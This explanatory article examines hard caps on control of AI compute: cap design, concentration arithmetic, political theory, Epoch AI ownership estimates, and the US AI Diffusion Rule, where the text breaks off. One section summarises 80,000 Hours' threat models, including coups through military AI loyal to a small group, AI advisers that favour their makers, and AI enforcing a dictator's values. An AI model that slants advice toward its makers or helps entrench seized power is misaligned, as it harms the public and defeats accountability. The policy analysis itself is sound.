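# Hard caps on control of critical infrastructure and AI computing power

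## What a hard cap is and why it might limit power

A hard cap is a fixed limit on how much of a resource one actor may control, whether or not that actor has misbehaved. In Texas, for example, a company that generates electricity may not own and control more than 20 percent of the generating capacity that can serve its region of the grid, even if nobody has proved that it overcharged a customer or shut out a rival. Governments have also imposed hard caps on banks and broadcasters, and in 1922 the largest naval powers accepted them for their own battleships. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now propose hard caps on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. They fear that advanced AI could let a small group inside a company or a government gather so much power that nobody could take it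 back.

The Texas limit is a share cap, which is set as a percentage of a total. An absolute cap is a fixed quantity, such as a number of chips or a tonnage of warships. Under a share cap, a company may grow as fast as it likes if the rest of the industry keeps pace, but it can also break the rule without growing if its rivals shrink. Compliance with an absolute cap is easier to check because it doesn't depend on rivals' size, but a number of chips that looks generous one year may be far too strict or too loose to matter five years later. An absolute cap also doesn't ensure that there are several holders, since one actor may lawfully have everything if the total is smaller than the cap.

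A hard cap is a structural limit, meaning a rule on what an actor may own or combine. Another structural limit is structural separation, which bans owning two layers of an industry at once, such as cloud computing and AI models. Conduct rules govern what an actor may do with what it owns, such as a duty to serve rivals at the price it charges itself. American antitrust law mostly regulates conduct. A firm may lawfully hold a monopoly that it won with a better product, and the government must show that the firm gained or kept the monopoly by excluding others. Economists have a reason to prefer this approach. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that measures concentration along the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a rising share can mean that an efficient firm is winning customers, so regulators need to know why concentration rose. A hard cap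 applies whatever the reason, so it will sometimes penalise a firm for being good at its work, but it needs no trial about motives and can take effect before any harm occurs.

### What a cap has to specify

Every cap needs a resource to count, a denominator (the total against which a share is measured), an attribution rule for deciding which holdings belong to one actor, and an enforcer. A cap's strength depends largely on these choices, and a figure such as 20 percent means very little without them.

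The choice of resource to cap matters a great deal for AI because concentration varies so much across the supply chain. Akimitsu finds that a dozen providers share the use of the most advanced models, while one firm does close to 90 percent of the advanced packaging that AI chips require and a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A 20 percent cap on those machines would be unworkable today because there is no second supplier. The authority would have to forbid four fifths of the output or wait for competitors to appear.

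A company's share also depends on the total it is measured against. Suppose a company runs 300,000 chips in a country that has one million, out of three million in the world. It holds 30 percent of the national total and 10 percent of the global one. Measurements of real industries also depend on the area chosen. Akimitsu cites research by Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues which found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally but fell locally between 1990 and 2014.

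The attribution rule determines how compute held through subsidiaries, leases, partners and minority stakes counts toward a company's share. A company might own 15 percent of a country's compute, rent another 10 percent from a data-centre operator, and hold a large minority stake in a developer with 8 percent. Depending on the rule, its share is 15, 25 or 33 percent. It stays below a 20 percent cap only if the rule counts just the compute it owns directly.

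Finally, a cap needs an enforcer to measure holdings and act on a breach, either by blocking further purchases or by ordering divestiture, a forced sale of assets that brings the holder back under the limit. The enforcer needs legal authority over the holder. Akimitsu argues that American antitrust authorities lack this authority over the most concentrated stages of the AI supply chain, because those stages are under foreign or state control. Enforcement is also difficult when the holder is the enforcer's own government, because an agency that answers to a president is badly placed to enforce a limit on the state's own chips.

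### The arithmetic

If each of n holders has at most a fraction c of the total, together they have at most n × c. Their shares must add up to 1, so n must be at least 1/c. A 20 percent cap (c = 0.2) therefore guarantees at least five holders, and a 5 percent cap guarantees at least twenty.

A cap also limits the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which antitrust authorities use to measure concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of all holders' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. Under a cap of 100c percent, each squared share is at most 100c times the share itself. The shares sum to 100, so the index cannot exceed 100c × 100, or 10,000c.

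If a cap limits each holder to a share c of the resource, controlling more than half takes at least m holders, where m is the smallest whole number for which m × c exceeds one half. With a 5 percent cap, ten holders can control at most half, so a majority takes at least eleven.

| Cap on each holder | Fewest possible holders | Ceiling on the HHI | Fewest holders with a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
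| 30 percent | 4 | 3,000 | 2 |
| 20 percent | 5 | 2,000 | 3 |
| 10 percent | 10 | 1,000 | 6 |
| 5 percent | 20 | 500 | 11 |

American agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, according to Akimitsu, so an industry can satisfy a 20 percent cap and still count as highly concentrated. Conversely, a market with one firm at 30 percent and seventy firms at 1 percent each has an index of only 970, although the largest firm is far over a 20 percent cap. The two can disagree because the index describes the whole market, while a cap is aimed at its largest firm. Akimitsu's scores are about 1,150 for the use of advanced models, 1,410 for cloud platforms, 8,100 for advanced packaging, and the maximum of 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips.

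This arithmetic does not show that the holders act independently. Three companies at the 20 percent limit can agree on a common plan in one meeting, and they may share investors, a chip supplier or a government that can command them all. A lower cap makes such an agreement harder to reach and to hide, because eleven parties have fifty-five relationships to manage, while three parties have only three. A majority may also be the wrong threshold. If an industry has little spare capacity, one company with 15 percent can be a pivotal supplier, meaning that demand cannot be met without it, and can make threats on its own.

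### Three grounds for dividing power

An early argument for dividing power comes from constitutional design. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison argued that the internal structure of the proposed American government, rather than external provisions, had to keep its branches within their powers. Each branch needed a will of its own, and its officers needed the constitutional means and personal motive to resist encroachment by the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, and he thought people set rival interests against each other in private affairs as well as public ones. He expected the legislature to predominate, and his remedy was to split it.

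A cap on compute resembles that last step, but by Madison's reasoning it falls short, because it is itself an external provision and creates rivals without giving them any means to stop one another. A company with a fifth of the chips has no veto over a competitor's plans and may not want one. The number of rivals also matters. Madison thought an unjust majority would rarely form in a large republic because it contains so many interests and sects. He expected small societies to fall easily to factions, and five companies would be a very small society. He also considered a power that stands above all the factions and protects the weak, but rejected it because such a power might turn against everyone. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) apply his scheme to AI, proposing checks and balances among the people, the state, enterprises and AI systems themselves,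 but they concede that these mechanisms presuppose a political order already able to distribute power.

Madison worried about how rulers would use their power, but the philosopher Philip Pettit objects to anyone holding arbitrary power, even if they never use it. He belongs to the republican, or neo-republican, school, for which political liberty means non-domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines this as independence from arbitrary power. On this view the slave of a kindly master is unfree because the master could interfere at will. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Pettit gave the example of the American colonists in the 1760s. When Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax the colonists hated, it also declared that it was entitled to impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists kept complaining because they still had a master. Pettit extends the point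 to private power, such as a factory owner's over his workers.

This supports a cap better than a conduct rule, because the complaint is about a capacity that exists before anyone abuses it. But domination in Pettit's sense depends on whether power is arbitrary, and size is only a rough guide to that. A company with 60 percent of a resource may dominate nobody if courts and regulators control it closely, while one with 10 percent can dominate customers who cannot switch to another supplier. Also, if the mere ability to interfere is enough for domination, then any three companies that could form an alliance under a 20 percent cap already threaten everyone else's freedom, even if they never speak to each other, and hardly any distribution of holdings would be acceptable.

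The remaining argument is that economic power buys political power, which then protects it. Market power gives companies both the money to seek political influence and a reason to seek it. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, observed that some of the largest corporations of 2015 had more lawyers than the US Justice Department and enough money to capture a majority of elected representatives through donations, lobbying and bribes. This shows that companies could afford such capture, but not that it happens. If economic and political power do reinforce each other this way, a legislature can pass a cap most easily while the companies it would restrain are still too small to stop it.

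*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) formally models a version of the loop. It separates de jure power, which political institutions allocate, from de facto power, which groups have through wealth, weapons or organisation. In each period, a small elite and a large body of citizens compete for control. The elite's power is φS, where S is its total spending on influence and φ is how effective that spending is. The citizens' power is ω + η, where ω is a random term for how well they organise and η is the formal advantage democracy gives them (zero otherwise). Whichever group has more power sets economic policy for the current period and chooses the political regime for the next. Citizens could also spend on influence, but in equilibrium they do not, because each has too little to gain.

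Each member of the elite spends on influence until another dollar brings in only a dollar of expected benefit. If money works equally well under both regimes, a move to democracy leads the elite to spend exactly η/φ more, which cancels the citizens' new advantage and leaves elite control as likely as before. Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate this with the American South after the Civil War, where former slaves gained the vote but landowners preserved low-wage plantation labour through disenfranchisement, restrictions on movement and violence. In an extension of the model, where regimes are harder to change than economic policy, they describe a "captured democracy" that survives for long periods while the elite still gets its preferred policies.

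The most interesting result for hard caps concerns the size of the elite, M. Members divide the gains from control, so when M rises, each has less to win and spends less pursuing them, and the elite's chance of ruling falls. A cap that replaced two owners with ten would seem to have this effect. But Acemoglu and Robinson warn in a footnote that the effect is ambiguous under more general assumptions, because there are more contributors although each contributes less. The model also treats the elite as individuals, whereas ten companies with the same shareholders and a competent trade association might lobby much as two did.

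Their discussion of reform is perhaps the better guide. New formal rights tend to last when they give citizens a very large advantage, or when they come with measures that reduce what the elite can gain from control or how effectively it can use money in politics. A strict cap on a valuable resource could plausibly reduce both. In the model, however, a moderate increase in the citizens' advantage makes elite rule more likely, because the elite has more to lose and fights harder. By analogy, a loose cap might do harm by provoking a campaign against it without weakening the campaigners much.

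### Why AI might weaken the existing checks

Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to produce goods and pay taxes. Any of them can refuse, and a ruler falls if enough of them do. Elections and courts rest partly on this dependence. AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers would remove it.

The fullest general account of where that might lead is *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on which problems to work on. It starts with how many people large undertakings have needed. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million today. Somebody had to persuade all those people that the work was at least acceptable. With AI workers, a small group could act on that scale without persuading anyone. Automating a large fraction of human labour,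 even if not all of it, would shift power to whoever owns the systems.

80,000 Hours describes three ways power could then become concentrated. First, a group might seize a government or another institution, for example through a coup using military AI systems that answer to it. Second, economic forces might concentrate power more slowly. A government that draws most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy and productive, and a company or country with a monopoly on advanced AI might eventually outgrow the rest of the world combined. That is still a long way off, since no country accounts for more than a quarter of world output and no company for as much as 1 percent. Third, people might become less able to understand events and organise in response, which 80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference. The causes could include secrecy, the speed of events,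 AI advisers that favour their makers, and personalised lobbying of individual legislators. 80,000 Hours expects the three routes to reinforce each other and reports that experts disagree about which matters most.

A cap on compute would most directly limit the economic route to power, and would limit seizures of power to the extent that they need a very large AI workforce. It would do less to limit the influence of a biased AI adviser that has a hundred million users but runs on a modest number of chips. Two further gaps follow from the profile's account. First, if AI systems begin to improve AI systems, one developer's systems could become far more capable than its rivals' with the same compute, so developers with equal shares of chips could have very unequal power. Second, as companies replace their staff with AI, a few executives may come to control each company, and a cap on what the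 company holds would not change how many people control it.

The main argument for acting early is lock-in, the prospect that one group's rule becomes very hard to reverse. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons to expect it. Strikes and uprisings lose their force once the economy and the army run without human labour. AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's values indefinitely after the dictator dies. A single global power would face no foreign rival, and even if several powers remained, one state might use threats to make the others recognise its regime permanently. If this is right, a rule that applies only after misconduct is proven could take effect after the people who might enforce it have lost the ability to do so. That is a strong reason to consider limits on holdings, but only to the extent that the prediction can be trusted, and 80,000 Hours calls the economic routes "quite speculative".

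80,000 Hours also gives reasons to doubt the danger. AI may never become powerful enough, the feedback from AI research into better AI may be weak, and existing institutions may respond in time, since almost everyone, including most people who are powerful now, stands to lose if power becomes concentrated. Some concentration could even reduce other dangers, because a sole developer has no competitor to race against and misuse is less likely when fewer people have dangerous capabilities. 80,000 Hours suggests spreading power over AI by sharing access to the best systems, building data centres in democracies outside the United States and requiring more transparency, rather than by limiting ownership. It also warns that measures that make it harder for a company to seize power can make it easier for officials to do so. This warning is especially relevant to caps, because a cap that binds every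 company but not the government that enforces it would leave that government as the only actor with no limit on what it can hold.

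## Proposals to cap the computing power one company may hold

In September 2026 Greg Jensen, Managing Chief Investment Officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, suggested in an interview with the technology news site The Information that regulators might limit how much compute a single company can own. His profile on Bridgewater's website, *Greg Jensen*, dates the interview to 17 September and summarises his main argument, that regulators should treat the largest holders of AI compute like systemically important banks.

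杨's *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管*, an account of the interview for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports two separate ideas from Jensen. He would place any company with more than a certain share of American or world compute, for example 5 percent, under extra supervision, but the company could still buy more chips. He also thought a hard cap on one company's compute might be acceptable, and he compared it with position limits, which restrict how large a holding one trader can build up in some financial markets. 杨's account gives no figure for the cap.

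The two comparisons also suggest different dangers. Supervisors watch very large banks because one failure can bring down others, and they try to make those banks more careful without necessarily making them smaller. Position limits stop a trader from cornering a market and squeezing everyone who needs the commodity, which is much closer to the fear of concentrated power. Jensen seems to worry about accidents at least as much as concentrated power. In a podcast he recorded the same month, he cited the hacking of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as an early warning, according to the newspaper Gestión's report *Gurú de inversiones lanza sombría advertencia sobre auge de la IA*. He also suggested making developers liable for crimes their programs commit.

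Gestión adds that Jensen was an early investor in OpenAI and Anthropic. This is relevant to his proposal because both companies rent nearly all their compute, so a rule about ownership would apply to the companies they rent from. CNA's *Government engagement with AI creates more uncertainty for investors, Bridgewater CIOs warn* reports that in July he and his fellow investment chiefs told clients that regulation could destabilise spending on AI by lowering returns or making them harder to predict.

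The idea of a compute quota starts from a comparison with spectrum caps, which limit how much radio spectrum one mobile operator may hold. The purpose is similar enough, but the same mechanics would not work for chips. The amount of usable spectrum changes little from year to year, and a regulator knows who holds it because it issued the licences. Chips are private property, and nobody keeps an official list of them. Luke Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. A compute regulator would have to create the list and then keep recalculating each company's share.

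### Which companies would exceed a cap

The best public estimates of ownership come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about 5 million of these, a quarter of the total, mostly in the form of TPUs, chips it designed itself. The table compares the estimates for the five largest owners, including their shares of the 20 million, with three possible caps.

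| Company | Compute owned (millions of H100-equivalents) | Share of world total | Caps it would exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 25 percent | 5, 10 and 20 percent |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17 percent | 5 and 10 percent |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | 12 to 13 percent | 5 and 10 percent |
| Meta | about 2.3 | 11 percent | 5 and probably 10 percent |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5 percent | perhaps 5 percent |

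Epoch AI estimates that these five American companies, often called hyperscalers because they run the largest fleets of data centres, held 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents in its two main data centres, less than 3 percent of the total.

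A 20 percent cap would require Google to give up about a million H100-equivalents. A 10 percent cap would require four companies to give up a little over 5 million, around a quarter of the world's AI compute. A 5 percent cap would require companies to give up more than 9 million, or nearly half. It is hard to see who could take that many, since everyone outside the top five, including every company in China, owns fewer than 6 million in total.

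The squared shares of the five companies give an HHI of roughly 1,240, which American agencies would not call highly concentrated, even though Google is well over a 20 percent cap. Akimitsu's figure for cloud platforms is similar, at 1,410, but it is based on revenue, which Akimitsu labels a proxy for installed compute. Using revenue changes which company looks dominant. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon took 28 percent of world spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 15 percent, according to ServerNews' *Рынок облачных услуг во II квартале показал самый высокий темп роста*, which cites the market analysts Synergy Research Group. A 20 percent cap would therefore apply to Amazon but not Google if it were based on cloud revenue, and to Google but not Amazon if it were based on chips.

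Any such list also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is two fifths of the computing power Google owned nine months earlier. Google may not own all of the new chips, because Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

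### Where in the supply chain a cap would work

A cap has no effect where every company is already below it, and companies cannot all comply where there are too few of them. Akimitsu's measurements include examples of both. The most popular provider of advanced models has 19 percent of use, so by this measure a 20 percent cap would change nothing. But the data come from one platform that routes requests to many models, and they miss people who go to a developer directly, so the true leader may well be above 20 percent. Further up the supply chain, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so they cannot all be under 20 percent, and the largest has about 57 percent. One company supplies about 86 percent of the AI chips themselves.

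Ownership of finished chips falls between these extremes. One company owns more than 20 percent, and several others could expand. The five largest owners are all American, which gives the US government a legal authority over most of the world's AI compute that it lacks over packaging and lithography. A cap is more likely to work at this layer than at any other.

Concentrated ownership of compute also gives the owner more ways to pressure customers than concentrated ownership of a rare material does. Akimitsu uses the standard economic result that a 1 percent rise in the price of an input raises the cost of the product by θ percent, where θ is the input's share of total cost. For gallium, a metal used in some chips and produced almost entirely by China, θ is tiny. China could double the price with little effect on chipmakers, so its power lies in refusing to sell. For an AI developer, θ for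 compute is large. If compute makes up 60 percent of a developer's costs, a 30 percent rise in rental prices raises those costs by 18 percent. An owner of compute can therefore hurt a customer by charging more as well as by cutting it off, and higher prices are easier to pass off as ordinary business.

A cap on companies would not spread compute among countries, since twenty American companies with 5 percent each would satisfy it. Akimitsu finds the same pattern in the organisations that develop advanced models. Their HHI is around 500 when each is counted separately but about 5,500 when they are grouped by country.

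### A company that rents its compute

The main difficulty in writing a compute cap is deciding which company to attribute computing power to. OpenAI is a good test case because it, like Anthropic, owns very little of the hardware it uses. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.19 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI rented its chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave.

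The denominator is uncertain too. Some of the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold were still in transit or awaiting installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. It is also unclear whether to count the machines that cloud companies use to sell access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI doesn't control. Counting them would add about 25 percent to OpenAI's total, and perhaps as much as 50 percent. The next table applies these choices to the same company on the same date, using the 25 percent figure.

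| What counts as OpenAI's compute | Share of 20 million sold | Share of 16 million operating | Share of 12 million operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only chips it owns | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| All the compute it uses | 8.7 percent | 10.9 percent | 14.5 percent |
| That, plus cloud companies' machines running its models | 10.9 percent | 13.6 percent | 18.2 percent |

Under a 10 percent cap, OpenAI could be far below the limit or at almost twice the limit, depending on whether the cap counts the computing power a company owns or the computing power it uses. Jensen's supervision threshold is ambiguous in the same way, because 杨's report uses the Chinese words for "own" and "control" interchangeably. OpenAI and Anthropic would both come under supervision if the threshold counts the computing power they use, but neither would if it counts only what they own.

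Whether a cap should apply to ownership or use depends on the danger it is meant to address. A company that rents out chips can raise the price or end the contract, so an ownership cap suits the fear that a few owners could dictate terms to the rest of the industry. But the company renting the chips decides which models to train and what work to give them. If the fear is that a small group might direct an enormous AI workforce, the cap should apply to use, because an ownership cap would miss the computing power that the group rents. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site. The deal moved control over what those machines do from xAI to Anthropic without changing either company's ownership share.

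A cap that counted only the compute a company uses itself would miss what it owns and rents to others. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Without the compute that customers rent, Google's share might fall from 25 percent to somewhere above 12 percent, and it could stay below a 20 percent cap by renting out more. It would still own the machines and could take them back when the contracts ended. Instead of choosing between ownership and use, a regulator could test both, counting every chip once in each test. That would ensure that there were several owners and several users, but not that they were independent of one another. Google and Amazon, for example, both rent compute to Anthropic while developing models that compete with it.

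Joint ventures also make it harder to decide which company holds the compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors share ownership of some of xAI's data centres and will share ownership of Hyperion, a large site that Meta is building. Epoch AI informally credits such compute to the technology company behind it. That is reasonable for a research database, but a company facing a forced sale would dispute that attribution in court.

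Reserved capacity may be the biggest omission. By the end of June 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta had about $2.3 trillion of commitments that did not yet appear on their balance sheets, including long-term equipment purchases and leases, according to Singh in *Inside $1.46 trn AI spending spree reshaping the world's biggest tech firms*. That was more than four times the total a year earlier, and more than the $1.46 trillion of physical assets the four companies already held. Not all of this is for AI, but a cap that covers only installed chips would miss the computing power that companies have already contracted for. Counting firm orders would fix this, though some reserved capacity never arrives, and a company might place orders just to block a rival.

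The effect of a cap also depends on whether it is a share of national or world compute. Jensen mentioned both. Epoch AI's ownership data assigns chips to companies, not places, and American companies often build abroad, so the data can't show what share of the compute in the United States a company holds. But xAI has 550,000 H100-equivalents in its two main data centres, both in Memphis, Tennessee. It would hold more than 5 percent of the national total if the United States had fewer than 11 million, even though it holds far less than 5 percent of the world total.

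### Measuring compute and checking the reports

A law that caps computing power needs a unit of measurement as well as a rule for attributing compute to companies. Counting chips is simplest, but one of Google's seventh-generation TPUs performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. A cap on the number of chips would let a company more than double its compute by replacing old chips with new ones.

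Measuring computing power in H100-equivalents accounts for differences in chip speed. But the conversion relies on the manufacturer's peak figures, and chips also differ in memory and software. Epoch AI calls the conversion approximate and says it is most accurate for training models. A company close to a cap would have good reason to argue that its chips were slower in practice than the manufacturer's figures indicate.

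Electricity use is easier to observe from outside, since a large data centre needs a grid connection, which is hard to hide. But chips do more computation per megawatt every year. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, while its computing power quadrupled each year. At that rate, a fixed limit in megawatts would still have let computing power grow by about a third a year. The law would also have to specify where to measure power, because a whole site draws about twice the rated power of its chips.

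Epoch AI's error ranges give a rough idea of how precise an estimate each kind of evidence allows. Epoch AI considers each range 90 percent likely to contain the true value.

- For xAI, whose compute sits mostly in two large and well-studied data centres, the range runs from 10 percent below the central estimate to 14 percent above it.
- For OpenAI, which disclosed its total power but not its chips, the range is 28 percent below to 25 percent above.
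- For Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory inside Google, it is 36 percent below to 61 percent above, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its compute among its own projects and its cloud customers.

Information about sites and power would be enough to show that Google is far over 10 percent, but not whether OpenAI is at 9 percent or 12. A regulator could determine that only if companies had a duty to report both what they own and how they allocate it.

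The chip sellers already have much of this information. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers have to estimate it. Nvidia says that its five largest customers provide slightly over half of its data-centre revenue, and the researchers divide that among the five using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. A regulator with access to sales records could skip most of this work, and would have few records to collect because so few firms design and package the chips. But Nvidia often sells through server assemblers, so the regulator would also have to trace each chip to its final buyer.

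A chip registry would record the owner and location of every advanced chip and require an update whenever one was sold or moved. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, suggests combining a central registry with technology in the chips that verifies where they are. The verification matters because paper records fail when people want to evade them. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Smuggling on that scale would hardly affect a cap on each company's share of computing power, since 100,000 chips is about half of one percent of the world total. A more serious weakness is that the registry would not show whose models are running on a chip. A cap on use would therefore depend on cloud companies' billing records, which would show this.

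### How much time a regulator would have

A company's share of computing power can change faster than most legal processes move. If a company starts with 10 of the world's 100 units of compute and triples its holdings every year while everyone else's double, it will have 30 of 210 units after one year (14.3 percent), 90 of 450 after two (20 percent) and 270 of 990 after three (27.3 percent). The ratio of its compute to everyone else's grows by half each year.

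Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, against roughly threefold for the world as a whole. Its researchers calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent developers, together held 20 percent of the world's compute and kept up that pace, their share would reach about 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. They call the calculation naive, and the trend cannot continue much past that point. But the gap in growth rates had not closed by late 2026. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, he found that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing only about 2.5 times a year.

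In the example, the regulator has two years to act while the company grows from 10 to 20 percent. It would probably need the first year to define terms, collect reports and deal with the initial lawsuits, and by then the company would be at 14.3 percent. Jensen's two ideas fit together here, because a company on the same path takes almost four years to get from 5 percent to 20. If supervision began at 5 percent, the regulator would have reliable figures and some knowledge of the company's orders well before the cap became relevant.

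Rapid growth also makes a cap easier to enforce in one respect, because the regulator can usually avoid forced sales. To hold the company at 20 percent in the third year, the regulator would have to limit its purchases to 90 units instead of 180. If the regulator acted too late and the company reached 27.3 percent, a one-year ban on new purchases would bring its share down to 15.8 percent without dismantling any data centres, provided that everyone else doubled again. Either measure would delay whatever the company had planned to do with the missing chips, and its customers might bear much of the burden.

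A company at a 20 percent cap could add one unit of computing power for every four that others added. It would therefore gain from helping friendly companies buy chips, perhaps by funding the purchases in return for priority access to the capacity. If the rule for attributing computing power to companies ignored such arrangements, the cap would be fairly easy to escape.

### Whether better algorithms defeat the cap

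The main technical objection is that compute is a poor measure of what AI can do, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, after three years a company could do with the same number of chips what would once have taken 27 times as many.

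One answer is that research into algorithms also needs compute, so a cap might slow the improvements. Barnett tested this by listing 36 innovations in the initial training of language models, all used by the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he estimated how many arithmetic operations the original experiments took and how fast the researchers' hardware was. One figure can be high when the other is low. The experiments behind the transformer, the design underlying nearly all current language models, ran on a single machine with eight chips. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took very few operations in total, but the researchers needed a large cluster to test it.

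He then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap. A very strict cap, set at either the compute that trained GPT-2 (a 2019 model) or the equivalent of eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Barnett's method could underestimate or overestimate the compute an innovation needs. It counts only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts, most of the later work to confirm that an idea holds at full scale, and the leading companies' private research. But it may overestimate the need because researchers with little compute would have used it more carefully. The hardware behind a typical innovation also roughly doubled in speed each year, and Barnett projects that it will reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A cap at that level might have more effect.

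These are absolute caps meant to slow AI down, not limits on the share of compute one company may own. Five percent of the compute sold by the end of 2025 is a million H100-equivalents, or 125,000 times the eight-chip limit. A company at a 5 percent cap could carry out every experiment on Barnett's list, so his results give no reason to think that a share cap would slow research. They also suggest that smaller companies can contribute important ideas, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants several capable developers.

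Algorithmic improvements weaken a share cap if one company keeps them secret, because its share of chips then understates its share of capability. If everyone gets them, all chips become more useful by the same factor and relative positions stay the same. Suppose a company has 20 percent of the world's compute and algorithms three times as efficient as anyone else's, which is about a one-year lead. Its chips do the work of 60 units while the other 80 percent do the work of 80, so it has 43 percent of the effective total. With a two-year lead it would have 69 percent. A cap on chips doesn't limit this algorithmic advantage, but it would still help, since without one the same company might have half the chips as well as the better algorithms.

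### What happens if the boom ends

The discussion so far assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned in November 2026 that an AI bust would let the leading companies absorb their rivals. The expansion depends on investors' willingness to finance it, according to a Bridgewater note reported by CNA, and Epoch AI estimates that spending on chips and data centres already consumes most of the largest owners' operating profits. Some of these owners could withstand a fall in demand better than others. Singh puts Oracle's hidden debt at about $273 billion, largely because of long leases for data centres that serve OpenAI. Google and Meta, by contrast, have large advertising businesses that use much of their AI compute and would still need it.

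A cap already in force would stop the strongest companies from buying up the computing power of those that fail. If Oracle collapsed and Google took over its compute, Google's share of the 2025 total would go from 25 to about 30 percent, and a 20 percent cap would forbid the purchase. But a ban on new purchases brings a company's share down only while others are buying, so in a shrinking industry the regulator would have to order sales, probably at very low prices. And if nobody bought Oracle's machines and the owners switched them off, Google's share would rise to about 26 percent even though Google had bought nothing.

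It is also unclear who the buyers would be. A 10 percent cap would exclude Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, the four companies most likely to have the money, at a time when smaller rivals were short of it. The government would then face great pressure to grant an exemption, on the grounds that selling to a giant is better than leaving expensive equipment idle. Legislators could decide in advance whether to allow exemptions and how soon an exempted buyer must get back under the cap. Otherwise, a cap that held through the boom might be waived in the bust, when the largest companies could gain most from exceeding it.

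## The US AI Diffusion Rule and its percentage limits on AI chips abroad

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that limited the percentage of a company's AI computing power that it could keep in particular places, but not how many chips it could own. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. The text still shows how a government might draft a compute cap, with a legal unit of computing power, a test of whose chips count, regular reports and penalties.

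The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau also has authority over many chips made abroad, because American export law covers foreign products made with certain American technology or software. The rule would have required a licence or an exemption to send an advanced AI chip to any country. The same requirement would have applied to the weights of the most advanced AI models (the numbers a model learns in training), unless the developer had published them.

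### Three groups of countries

The most trusted group was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could mostly buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent outsiders enough compute to train an advanced model. The bureau said it had chosen countries whose governments worked to prevent diversion (the transfer of chips to forbidden users) and whose companies would use AI to advance interests shared with the United States.

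At the other extreme, the bureau kept its existing near-ban on sales to China, Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea. All remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), fell into a middle group. It included India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), as well as some close American allies. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, while Poland and Portugal were in the middle group.

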